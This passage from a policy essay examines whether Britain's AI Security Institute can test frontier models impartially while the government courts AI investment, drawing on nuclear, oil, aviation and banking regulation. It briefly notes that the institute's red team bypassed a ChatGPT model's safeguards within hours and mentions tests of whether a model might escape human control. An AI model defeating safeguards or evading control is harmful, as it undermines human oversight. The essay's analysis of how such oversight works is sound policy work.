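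They also found that more regulators left for the private sector during booms, and that the better educated stayed for especially short periods. AI is in a boom, and AISI's testers are highly educated.

None of these studies could assign people to jobs at random, so each has to infer from patterns what employers were paying for.

### Which result applies to model testers

The answer probably differs between testing a model and deciding what to publish about it.

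Labs employ their own teams to attack their models, and those teams do much the same work as AISI's. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, told The New York Times that it had recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. AISI shares such findings privately, so OpenAI sees the testers' skill without being harmed by it. Breaking the model quickly is therefore one of the best ways for a tester to get a job there. The testers are in a similar position to deHaan's lawyers, whose future employers could watch them in court. A credit analyst's position is very different, because a harsh rating immediately costs the company money.

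That advantage disappears at publication, because the lab already knows how good the testers are by the time someone drafts the public report. A gentle summary then does not hurt their reputation and may please the lab, so the findings about credit analysts and patent examiners become more relevant. They are most relevant to institute leaders and senior officials, who usually have more say over the wording than testers do. A lab that hires a former director is also likely to want contacts and knowledge of government at least as much as technical skill. deHaan and colleagues' limited evidence on the Washington lawyers may be a warning here.

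The pay gap strengthens these incentives but doesn't determine their direction. Suppose a lab would pay a tester £1 million a year, which is £855,000 more than AISI's top ordinary salary. If a harsh finding changed the tester's chance of an offer by one percentage point, their expected pay would change by about £8,550 a year. It would rise if the finding impressed the lab more than it annoyed it, and fall if the opposite were true. A private finding would probably impress the lab more.

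On balance, the finding about skill applies better to testers, and the finding about favours applies better to the people above them. A tester's departure for a lab is therefore weak evidence of leniency, and might even suggest that the tester was good at finding flaws. A director's departure deserves more attention, because a director can influence what the public reads.

Researchers could in principle use Cornaggia and colleagues' method to check whether a report was milder when someone who worked on it later joined the lab. When AISI and the American evaluator test the same model separately, each report provides a benchmark for the other. But AISI is small, the two institutes have published few reports on the same models, and the British government doesn't publish the later jobs of junior testers.

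## What happened when other governments promoted and policed the same industry

Governments have tested frontier models for only about three years, mostly in private, so their record can't yet show whether wanting investment distorts the results. Nuclear power, offshore oil and aviation have much longer records. In each of these industries, a government body once had a duty to promote the companies it oversaw, and historians or investigators later examined its internal workings. They found evidence of a kind that outsiders have never seen about an AI evaluator, such as private safety advice and test results that officials had withheld.

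### The Atomic Energy Commission

In a 1954 law, the US Congress deliberately gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) three jobs: to keep making nuclear weapons, to encourage a private nuclear power industry and to protect the public from that industry's hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010), historians at the agency that later took over the AEC's safety work, write in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that the AEC considered growth more urgent than safety, though not more important. Utilities were reluctant to build reactors, and Congress threatened to make the AEC build them itself. Nobody set a similar deadline for safety, and officials assumed that scientists would solve the safety problems in time.

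In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build an advanced type of reactor, a fast breeder, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Outside safety advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) told it privately that they didn't have enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. While officials were still reviewing the application, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional committee that he was going to the ground-breaking ceremony. He was trying to show that the industry was making progress.

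The AEC refused to give the advisers' report to the governor of Michigan. It offered a copy to its oversight committee in Congress only if the committee kept it confidential. In August the commissioners granted a conditional permit by three votes to one. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that they would not ordinarily grant a permit before settling the safety questions, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

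The advisers' doubts, the promotional motive and the decision are all on record in this case. But the AEC's regulatory staff had recommended the permit, because the company agreed to run tests that would answer the advisers' questions, and the AEC could still refuse an operating licence later. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966 after a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant, but the accident did not harm the public.

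A later episode more closely resembles AI testing. By the late 1960s, reactors had become so large that experts feared a melted core could break out of the building meant to contain it. Public safety therefore depended heavily on emergency cooling systems, which engineers had tested very little. The AEC had been moving money from this research to its fast breeder programme. When researchers in Idaho finally ran experiments in late 1970 and early 1971, they used a simulated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches for a real one. About 90% of the emergency coolant ran out through the break that had caused the leak and never reached the core.

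The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result did not prove that the cooling systems would fail. But it came at a bad time for the AEC, when utilities and Congress wanted plants licensed faster and the agency's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was persuading President Nixon to back the fast breeder. The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet and withheld information about them even from its oversight committee.

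This is very like the hypothetical data-centre case. Officials withheld a worrying test result that arrived just as they were trying to get something they wanted. They did not forge anything, and Walker and Wellock do not mention any company asking the officials to stay silent.

The news got out anyway. The AEC had to hold hearings that lasted 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages, and they revealed that its own experts disagreed about its new cooling rules. The final rules made only small, though important, changes to the ones it had issued in June 1971, so its technical judgement had been fairly defensible. The secrecy probably harmed the agency more than the test result would have.

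### Splitting the AEC

Staff of the oversight committee had considered splitting the AEC as early as 1956. They advised against it, mainly because they thought a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Congress instead made the AEC publish its advisers' reports on licence applications and hold public hearings. The AEC disliked these reforms but accepted them because they were attached to a bill it wanted to insure reactor owners against accidents.

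By 1974, both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to split up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the regulator created by the split. Critics thought the AEC regulated too leniently, while the industry wanted faster licensing. The AEC's regulatory staff had grown by about 50% between 1965 and 1970, but its caseload had grown by about 600%. After the Arab oil embargo, Nixon asked Congress for an agency that could concentrate on licensing and, presumably, speed it up. The Senate Committee on Government Operations (1974), in its report on the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, gave the other reason for the split, "growing criticism that there is a basic conflict" between regulating the industry and promoting it.

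The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in January 1975, and a separate agency took over research and promotion. The NRC (2014) has since credited the split with "ensuring credible oversight of the nuclear industry", but a regulator can be expected to write favorably about its own founding.

Four years later, the worst accident at an American commercial nuclear plant happened under the new regulator. In March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and let coolant escape. The operators misread the situation and sharply reduced the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The containment held and very little radioactivity escaped. The NRC had no duty to promote the industry, but it had shared the industry's assumption that the main danger was a large pipe breaking. Similar faults had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had connected the reports.

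The NRC's independence has also needed defending. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) describes how the NRC and the Energy Department, which inherited the promotional work, survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s. A 2024 law required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners.

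Supporters of these changes argue that an agency responsible only for safety gets blamed for accidents but not for the power stations that nobody builds, so it may reject too many proposals. This is a real drawback of separating the two duties, but it would be much smaller for an AI evaluator, which can't reject anything.

### Drilling revenue and drilling safety

The AEC promoted nuclear power largely for national prestige. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) had a more direct reason to want its industry to grow, because it leased seabed to oil companies and collected the government's royalties on what they pumped. It also inspected their rigs. According to Grossman (2011), Interior Secretary James Watt created the agency in 1982 to expand offshore drilling.

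On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing eleven workers. The well leaked for almost three months. According to Rusch's *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*, the presidential commission that investigated attributed the immediate causes to mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. The crew had misread a pressure test meant to show whether cement had sealed the well. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated offshore drilling in US waters, had no rule that required this test or explained how to do it.

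The commission partly blamed the agency's design for such gaps. "From birth, MMS had a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling," it wrote, as quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. It also found that MMS lacked money and technical expertise. Bob Graham, a co-chair of the commission, said regulators lacked "the capacity and will" to demand high standards, according to the University of Alaska Anchorage's *Oil Spill Commission cites avoidable 'management failure' as Macondo blowout cause* (2011).

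An agency may avoid writing expensive rules because it wants revenue, or it may have too few engineers to know which rules to write. The history of one agency can't easily separate these explanations. The agency's best-known scandal doesn't settle the matter either, because the staff involved sold the government's oil and did not inspect rigs. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general found that nearly a third of the staff in one royalty programme had accepted gifts from oil companies.

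Within weeks of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion, the Interior Secretary announced that he would split the Minerals Management Service into separate offices for leasing, safety and revenue. All three stayed in the Interior Department, so one secretary was still responsible for both drilling and safety. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016) raised concerns about how the new safety bureau issued drilling permits. It also cited the more thorough precedent of mine safety, which Congress had moved out of the Interior Department in 1977.

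Britain's July 2026 reorganisation went further by putting AISI and the AI Growth Zones in different departments, though Narayan is a minister in both.

American waters haven't had another blowout nearly as bad as the one in 2010, but that doesn't show that the reform worked, because there were none that bad in the agency's first 28 years either.

### Japan's nuclear safety agency

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) had a conflict of interest because it belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power, much as AISI belonged to the ministry that signed agreements with the labs. Officials moved between jobs promoting nuclear power and jobs regulating it. In 2011 the utility Chubu Electric disclosed that NISA had asked it to get local people to put favourable questions about a nuclear project at a public meeting in 2007.

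On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi power station, owned by the utility TEPCO, and cut off the station's electricity. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The Japanese parliament set up its own inquiry, whose ten members came from outside government and held 900 hours of hearings.

The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012) found that the regulator, NISA, and the plant's operator, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cause a total loss of power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this, but did not order it to. The commission called the accident "manmade" and traced its root causes to the organisational and regulatory system rather than to the competence of particular people, according to the summary in beSpacific's *Report*.

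Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that the commission described the relationship between NISA and TEPCO as regulatory capture. The commission had a better basis for this than most people who use the term, because it could identify what the public had needed, protection against a known flood risk, and had evidence that the utilities had lobbied to avoid costly new requirements. But it also found that NISA's staff lacked expertise and relied on the company's. With the same staff, NISA might have made some of the same mistakes even if it had been outside the ministry.

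The Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced NISA in September 2012. It is attached to the environment ministry but makes its own decisions, and it restricts its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because there might be an active fault beneath it. This was the first such refusal under the rules introduced after Fukushima, and one that NISA would probably not have made.

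In 2023 the government moved the decision on how many years a reactor may operate from the authority to the economy ministry, but left the authority independent. The authority's five commissioners accepted the change by four votes to one, and they still check whether old reactors are safe.

### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) shows what can go wrong after a regulator loses its duty to promote an industry. Until 1996, American law required the FAA to promote civil aviation as well as keep it safe. That May, a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board, and in October Congress removed the duty to promote. The members who settled the final wording said they wanted to end the public's impression of a conflict and did not expect the change to affect how the agency worked.

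After the change, the FAA still needed manufacturers' help. The agency doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to approve designs on its behalf. Boeing pays the employees who approve its designs, and their managers want the aircraft finished. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for Boeing's 737 MAX.

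The MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilots' instruction. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings activated it, and two aircraft crashed. The crashes killed 346 people, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*.

Boeing had evidence that pilots might not respond to the software in time. In a flight simulator, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to recognise and respond to it, a situation the pilot called "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the simulator result, and Business Jet Traveler reports that it had no duty to.

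Even a completely impartial FAA official could not have acted on a test result that Boeing had kept to itself. A regulator's dependence on a company for information doesn't come from a duty to promote the industry, so removing that duty could not end it.

Some of the House committee's findings suggest that the FAA's promotional attitude also survived, about two decades after Congress had removed its duty to promote aviation. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020), FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", and FAA employees said in a survey that managers cared more about helping the industry reach its goals. Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf had also failed to alert it to possible safety problems. The Democratic majority's staff wrote the committee's report, and the survey measures only what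 employees believed about their managers. But the specific cases in which managers overruled experts are stronger evidence.

In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS and gave the FAA more control over which Boeing employees could act on its behalf. Congress kept letting company employees do some of the FAA's work because the agency still could not do it all. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it in place. The FAA's head told the Senate that the agency had been too hands-off. The FAA had already taken away Boeing's authority to certify each new MAX as fit to fly. In September 2025 it gave part of that authority back, and Boeing and the FAA would issue the certificates on alternate weeks.

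### Two supervisors for the same bank

Since the 1990s, American bank supervisors have similarly taken turns examining the same banks. This allowed *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) to compare how two supervisors with different interests judged those banks under the same rules, a comparison that no inquiry into a disaster can provide.

A state-chartered bank in the United States has both a state and a federal supervisor. Under a 1994 law, the two take turns examining many of these banks, with one exam every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. Each supervisor scores the bank from 1 (best) to 5, and a bad score can raise the price of deposit insurance or block a merger. Around 5,000 state-chartered banks had both kinds of supervisor in 2012, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, though not all of them took part in the rotation.

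Comparing the average scores given by state and federal supervisors would be misleading, because banks can choose their charter. Weak banks might seek out a lenient supervisor, whose average scores would then be worse because it oversaw weaker banks.

The rotation avoids this problem. Suppose a bank scores 1 from the state in 2001, 2 from the federal examiner in 2002, 1 from the state in 2003 and 2 from the federal examiner in 2004. Worsening finances could explain the 2002 score, but the bank's finances are unlikely to keep worsening and improving in step with a timetable it did not choose. Other banks are examined in the opposite order, so a bad year for the economy affects both supervisors' scores. If the pattern holds across thousands of banks, the difference must come from the supervisors themselves or from how banks behave when they know which one is coming.

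Federal examiners were stricter than state examiners between 1996 and 2010. In a 2013 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues report that federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. Most examinations left the rating unchanged. In a typical federal turn, downgrades outnumbered upgrades by about 7 for every 100 banks, and in the state turn that followed, upgrades outnumbered downgrades by about 5. The gap between federal and state examiners was widest in the management part of the score, where examiners have the most discretion.

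These numbers may understate the difference. Some banks seem to have tidied up their accounts in the six months before a federal examination, which would have improved their federal scores.

This doesn't show which supervisor was right, since the federal examiners could have been too harsh. But banks lent no less when federal examiners took their turn. And when the gap between a bank's past federal and state scores was larger by one standard deviation (a common measure of variation), the bank was 40% more likely to get into serious trouble later. State leniency therefore probably delayed changes that banks needed to make. Agarwal and colleagues caution that the link is a correlation, and that an economy in which no bank ever gets into trouble may be taking too few risks.

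### Why the state examiners were lenient

The local economy had the largest effect of any factor tested. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between federal and state scores grew by about half. A similar fall in house price growth widened it by about 20%. State examiners were therefore most lenient when banks were most likely to be in trouble, probably because they did not want to crack down on a bank that employed local people and lent to local businesses.

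Lack of expertise played a smaller part. States that spent more on training, or had more experienced examiners, scored banks more like the federal supervisors did. The study found no support for bribery or the revolving door as explanations. The lenient states sent a smaller share of their examiners into private finance, which Agarwal and colleagues take as a sign that those examiners were less skilled.

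Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) discussed capture more readily in an earlier draft, where they wrote that capture by the industry could explain some of the differences between states. CSBS (2012), the association of state bank supervisors, then sent them comments, and they thanked it for its feedback in the 2013 version. Academics routinely take comments from the people they study, and the later version includes a detailed test of the corruption theory, so better evidence may well explain the change. But a reader couldn't be sure of this from the two abstracts alone, just as a reader of an AISI report can't tell what a lab asked AISI to change.

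The study is the best evidence that officials who care about jobs can go easy on a company without being bribed, threatened or even asked. The rotation shows very clearly that it matters who the supervisor is, but less clearly why, because state and federal supervisors differ in many ways. For example, states charge banks fees and were about 30% more lenient towards a bank that was one standard deviation larger. The fees could explain this, since large banks pay more, but large banks also employ more people, are harder to understand and can more easily switch supervisors.

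### How far AI testing resembles these cases

The industrial cases are a skewed sample because inquiries usually follow disasters, a problem the bank study mostly avoids. Suppose a country has 50 safety regulators, 40 of which also promote their industry, and each has a 10% chance of presiding over a disaster, whatever its duties. On average there will be five disasters, four of them under a dual mandate. The inquiries into those four will each find a conflict of interest, because there was one, and readers will conclude that dual mandates are dangerous, even though in this example they have no effect on the risk.

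To find out whether regulators that also promote an industry have more disasters, researchers would need the disaster rate for regulators with and without that duty. The successes are hard to find because parliaments don't set up inquiries into an agency that promoted and policed an industry for 30 years without an accident. The bank study is less affected by this problem because it covers thousands of ordinary examinations, most of them of banks that never failed. Promotion also doesn't explain every disaster, since the agencies regulating Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX had no promotional duty at the time.

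The industrial cases are more useful as evidence of what officials do under pressure. The AEC hid a test result in 1971, when there had been no disaster to explain, and this would be worrying even if every cooling system had worked. An AI evaluator mainly produces information, so I would give that episode more weight than the oil spill. But it involves only one agency, so it shows that officials can hide results but not how often they do.

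All of these agencies also had powers that AISI and its American counterpart lack. The AEC could refuse a licence, MMS could stop a company drilling, and the FAA can ground an aircraft. Companies therefore had more to gain by influencing them than AI labs have by influencing their testers. A lenient decision by the AEC could let a company build an unproven reactor near Detroit, whereas a lenient report on an AI model changes only what people believe about it, because the lab was free to release it anyway.

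But the lack of powers makes an AI evaluator even more dependent on what companies choose to share. A lab can refuse to provide a model, whereas a bank can't turn its examiner away and Boeing could not sell the MAX without the FAA's approval. The evaluator's mistakes may also be harder to trace. Investigators could recover the flight recorders from the crashed aircraft, but if someone used a chatbot to plan an attack, they might never find out which model had helped or what its testers had known.

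Britain is a little like a state bank supervisor, in that it is a small jurisdiction dealing with large companies that can go elsewhere, and it badly wants the jobs. If the comparison holds, ministers will be most tempted to go easy on the labs when the British economy is weak. Nobody has tested this for AI. The bank study was possible because bank examinations followed a fixed timetable, and AI testing has none because labs and governments negotiate which models to test and when.

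Such pressure may affect AISI's testers as well as ministers. In the bank study, the lenient scores came from teams of examiners who visited the banks and read their loan files, not from politicians. However, those examiners lived in the states whose economies they seem to have been protecting, whereas most of AISI's testers probably don't live near a growth zone or have a particular stake in a data centre in the North East.

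The gap in the bank scores was also widest where examiners had to rely most on their own judgement. If AI testers are similar, the government's wish for investment is more likely to affect their verdict on whether a model might try to escape human control than to affect the result of a hacking test.

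## Safeguards and what each would cost

The British debate about safeguards has mostly concerned a law giving the state a right to test models. Such a law would probably cost more than the other safeguards, and it would not stop ministers from softening a report. They could do that as easily when a lab had to hand over its model as when it shared the model by choice.

### A legal right to test

If labs had to give AISI their models, they couldn't punish it for a harsh report by withholding the next one, and testers would have less reason to be gentle. Labour promised something close to this in its 2024 manifesto, which Ritchie quotes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*: "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In office, the government agreed that AI needed its own law, said it would soon consult on one, and planned to put AISI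 on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. According to media reports cited by the Tony Blair Institute, the bill was also going to make the labs' voluntary safety commitments, which include testing models before release, legally binding.

Ministers then shelved the plan. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems "at the point of use", according to UK Parliament records. Under this approach, a medical regulator handles AI in hospitals and a financial regulator handles it in banks. This suits many everyday products, but no sector's regulator is responsible for a chatbot that explains how to make anthrax. Ritchie argues that only the developer can fix such a danger, so the rules have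 to apply to the developer.

Pressure for a law grew in autumn 2026. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), mainly to protect people from discrimination and loss of privacy. Nine days later, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October, Breese reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go.

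Byrne's committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements and made recommendations on each. Four of the gaps bear directly on state testing:

- The government has no statutory power to get access to models.
- Nobody independently verifies the labs' safety claims.
- Labs don't have to produce evidence of safety before release.
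- The government can't restrict or halt a release.

The MPs wanted to protect and strengthen the voluntary cooperation that AISI relies on. But they pointed out that this cooperation doesn't guarantee early access or any action "when public and company safety assessments differ". They also doubted that one law would be enough. They asked for a strategy that might combine targeted rules, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

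On 30 November Andy Burnham gave MPs four principles, which Byrne published in a transcript. People should keep control of AI at every level and be able to intervene when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, perhaps embedded in the labs, should check whether developers are managing the risks. AI should serve good ends, with powerful models in the hands of "good actors". The third principle concerns independence from the labs, not from ministers. Burnham presented the principles as the start of an international conversation and did not tell MPs whether they would become law.

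A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Reynolds worried Britain might lose access to frontier models if it passed such a law. Officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access if a new regulator were created. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes Reynolds as saying that the matter is "not as easy" as passing a law. Days earlier, the head of MI6 had called for testing before release to become the norm.

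The government has given other reasons for preferring the voluntary approach. In evidence published by UK Parliament, the AI minister argued against "static forms of regulation" because the technology changes so quickly. Another minister told Parliament that developers respect AISI and that this "is why it has early access", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*. But that respect was not enough to protect AISI's access in September 2026, when the White House asked labs to withhold new models. A British law might not have been enough either, because Anthropic would have had to disobey one of the two governments, and the American government could do the company more harm.

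The more a lab would lose by leaving Britain, the less likely it is to leave. Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Suppose a lab earns 4% of its revenue there and the law requires 30 days of testing before British sales begin. Leaving would cost the lab 4% of its revenue every year, while waiting would cost at most a month of British sales for each new model, or about 0.3% of a year's revenue. Most companies would wait, so Britain would be more likely to get models late than not at all.

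Late access could also leave British companies spending that month defending themselves against attackers who already had the model. A law about sales would be weakest for models that are not yet on sale, which are the ones AISI most wants to access.

Reynolds may be right about access, but his department also runs the AI Growth Zones and the Sovereign AI fund, so he has a lot to lose if a lab takes offence. His argument would be more convincing from someone without that interest. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that AISI "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". But AISI is part of the government, so outsiders can learn little from this about what its testers would prefer.

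### The European Union's powers

The European Union already has the powers that Reynolds rejected, and more. Under its AI Act, the European Commission, through its AI Office, can demand documents about a general-purpose model, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to its source code. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can make the developer restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a lab with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. The Act does not require developers to get the office's approval before releasing a model.

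These enforcement powers took effect only on 2 August 2026, too recently to show much about how firmly the office will act. The labs' earlier behaviour is more informative. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the code of practice that helps developers show they comply with the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. So the three labs that have memoranda with Britain accepted binding rules in Europe instead of leaving. Britain couldn't be sure of the same response, because it is a smaller market, with about 70 million people compared with about 450 million in the EU.

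The EU's AI Act addresses access to models but leaves the conflict of interest in place. In February 2025 the Commission launched InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, and its AI Office has teams for innovation as well as safety. The Act allows the Commission to test a model but rarely requires it to. An official worried about losing an investment could choose not to open an investigation, and outsiders would then have no report to check. If Britain copied the Act and changed nothing else, ministers could still choose not to request a test, even though labs could no longer refuse one.

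### A regulator separate from the tester

An accurate report can currently lead to no action, because AISI has no powers and ministers may prefer to do nothing. A regulator with a legal duty to respond to such reports would make inaction harder. It is an open question whether AISI should be that regulator.

The campaign group ControlAI proposes turning AISI into an independent regulator that could enforce safety standards. This would keep the country's experts together. It would also give labs far more reason to influence AISI, which currently has little to offer an industry, on Stigler's account. A lab might also stop showing its weaknesses to testers who could fine it for them.

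Ritchie takes that last risk seriously and wants two bodies, with strict limits on what AISI can pass to the regulator. He points out that labs already trust AISI not to share confidential information with the competition and communications regulators, and that financial services solved a similar problem decades ago. He also thinks the voluntary system may fail anyway. A lab that AISI has told about a new danger may become liable for negligence if it does nothing, so labs could become warier of testing as their models get more dangerous.

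American aviation has used a barrier like this since 1976. Pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes the names before the aviation regulator sees the reports. The regulator promises not to use the reports to punish anyone, except after accidents or crimes. Pilots therefore have a reason to be candid with NASA, which can't ground them.

Removing names would be much harder in AI, because there are so few labs that a description of the flaw might identify the company. The barrier would also need an exception for emergencies, so that AISI could tell the regulator if, for example, a model could shut down a power grid. Labs would then worry about how broadly officials might interpret the exception. Ritchie's scheme would probably still be workable, but with a greater loss of candour than he suggests.

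A regulator without the expertise to understand AISI's results would also have to recruit experts from the small group of people that AISI hires from. Some politicians oppose a single AI regulator altogether, as Lord Harper did in a Lords debate in June, according to Parallel Parliament.

### A budget and a director that ministers can't touch

Ministers can influence AISI without editing its reports, by cutting its budget, delaying its publications or replacing its director. The abandoned plan to make AISI an arm's-length body would have reduced all these risks, though how much would have depended on the wording. The aim SCL reports for the statutory footing was to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers, not its independence from ministers.

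Britain has a good model in the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which forecasts the economy and the public finances. Until 2010 chancellors published their own forecasts, so the person who wanted to spend money also estimated how much there would be. A 2011 law requires the OBR to work objectively, transparently and impartially, and gives it a right to the government information it needs. The chancellor can't appoint or dismiss its chair without the consent of a Commons committee.

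In September 2022 the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced large tax cuts without an OBR forecast. The missing forecast was one of the reasons investors were alarmed, and he lost his job within weeks. The law had not stopped him from avoiding an unwelcome forecast, but people noticed because they expected one. AISI's reports are not expected at regular times, so a minister could cancel one with much less trouble.

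Independence might reduce AISI's influence. Its directors' warning reached the prime minister and then Parliament within a day, partly because they worked in the prime minister's office. However, independence doesn't seem to have reduced the OBR's influence much, since chancellors plan their budgets around its forecasts. Access to secrets is a more serious problem. A law could give AISI a right to information from the intelligence agencies, but the agencies might share less with an outside body than with colleagues.

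A weaker version would not need legislation. The government could publish a five-year budget for AISI, appoint its director for a fixed term and let a Commons committee question candidates before the appointment. At AISI's mid-2026 level of funding, the budget would commit about £330 million over the five years. A later government could break these commitments, but it would have to do so publicly.

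### Keeping deal-makers away from testers

Giving testing and investment to different people would remove the conflict of interest for any minister or official who now handles both. The July 2026 reorganisation split the two jobs between departments, but Narayan is still responsible for both AISI and the growth zones. Burnham could give the growth zones to another minister. Governments could also sign testing agreements separately from investment agreements, as Japan did, and bar the officials who negotiate deals from seeing test results before publication.

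In 2003 ten large American investment banks agreed with regulators to put a similar barrier between their share analysts and the bankers who sought business from the companies those analysts rated. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan et al., 2009) found that, after the agreement, analysts whose banks did business with a company were no more likely than others to recommend its shares. But they were still reluctant to advise selling them, and recommendations became less informative overall. A barrier inside government might also work only partly. It would stop a negotiator from asking for a kinder summary, but testers would still know which labs the government wanted to please.

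Giving responsibility for testing and investment to separate ministers would supposedly weaken the government's bargaining power, because a minister with both jobs can offer a lab public contracts and ask for better access in return. The events of September 2026 suggest that Britain gets little from this arrangement. Labs might find it inconvenient to deal with two ministers, but large companies do so routinely.

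### A public list of tests

A complete list of AISI's tests would make it much harder to hide an unwelcome result or delay it indefinitely. In 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the next government to do part of this by naming developers that didn't submit their models for testing. Burnham's second principle requires transparency from developers but not from AISI.

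Medicine offers some evidence that registers work. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, studied large, publicly funded American trials of heart disease treatment and prevention. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Only two of the 25 published later did, after researchers had begun to register in advance what they would measure. Treatments and methods also changed over that period, so registration may not explain the whole difference. But registration makes it harder for a researcher who planned to measure heart attacks to report only cholesterol.

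A list would benefit even an honest institute. In the earlier example with 1,000 models, outsiders who thought that AISI suppressed 30% of the flaws it found put the chance of a flaw after a clean report at 8.5%. If a list lowered their estimate of suppression to 5%, that chance would fall to 3.5% (29 of the 829 models with clean reports), and the minister with a 5% threshold could rely on clean reports again without any extra testing.

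The list could reveal a product that a lab had not announced, so AISI could add each test only after the model's release, or after a year if the lab never released it. Labs would dislike a list that showed a result had gone unpublished, because customers might assume the result was bad. AISI would also have to renegotiate any confidentiality promise that covered the existence of a test. But a lab that advertises its work with AISI would have little ground to object if AISI confirmed it.

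Someone would also have to check that the list was complete. American law requires many clinical trials to report results within a year of finishing, and Nicholas DeVito and colleagues (2020) found that only 41% did so on time.

### Job offers and recusal

Stricter employment rules would address individual conflicts, such as a director softening a report in the hope of a job at the lab. A good starting point is Chi Onwurah's unanswered question to ministers about when a conflict is too serious to be resolved by stepping aside from particular decisions. A workable rule would be that people can't stay in a post if they would have to step aside from most of its important decisions. This would rule out an AISI chair with a job at a frontier lab but allow a junior tester to leave one lab's models to colleagues.

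A ban on testers joining labs would be expensive. If the government made testers wait a year on full pay, the tester in the earlier example would lose the £855,000 difference between a lab's salary and AISI's. If ten people on AISI's top ordinary salary left each year, the government would pay £1.45 million a year, about 2% of AISI's budget, but the greater loss would be the people who never applied. Studies of other industries suggest that testers gain more from showing skill than from doing favours, so a waiting period would deter good recruits for little benefit.

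It makes more sense for the few people who control the wording of public reports. For everyone else, AISI could require staff to disclose job talks with a lab and stop working on that lab's models straight away, much as American law does. It could also publish how many testers leave for each lab, without naming the testers.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Governments could use private auditors to limit ministers' influence, but whoever pays the auditors can influence them too. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the best evidence on this, from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat.

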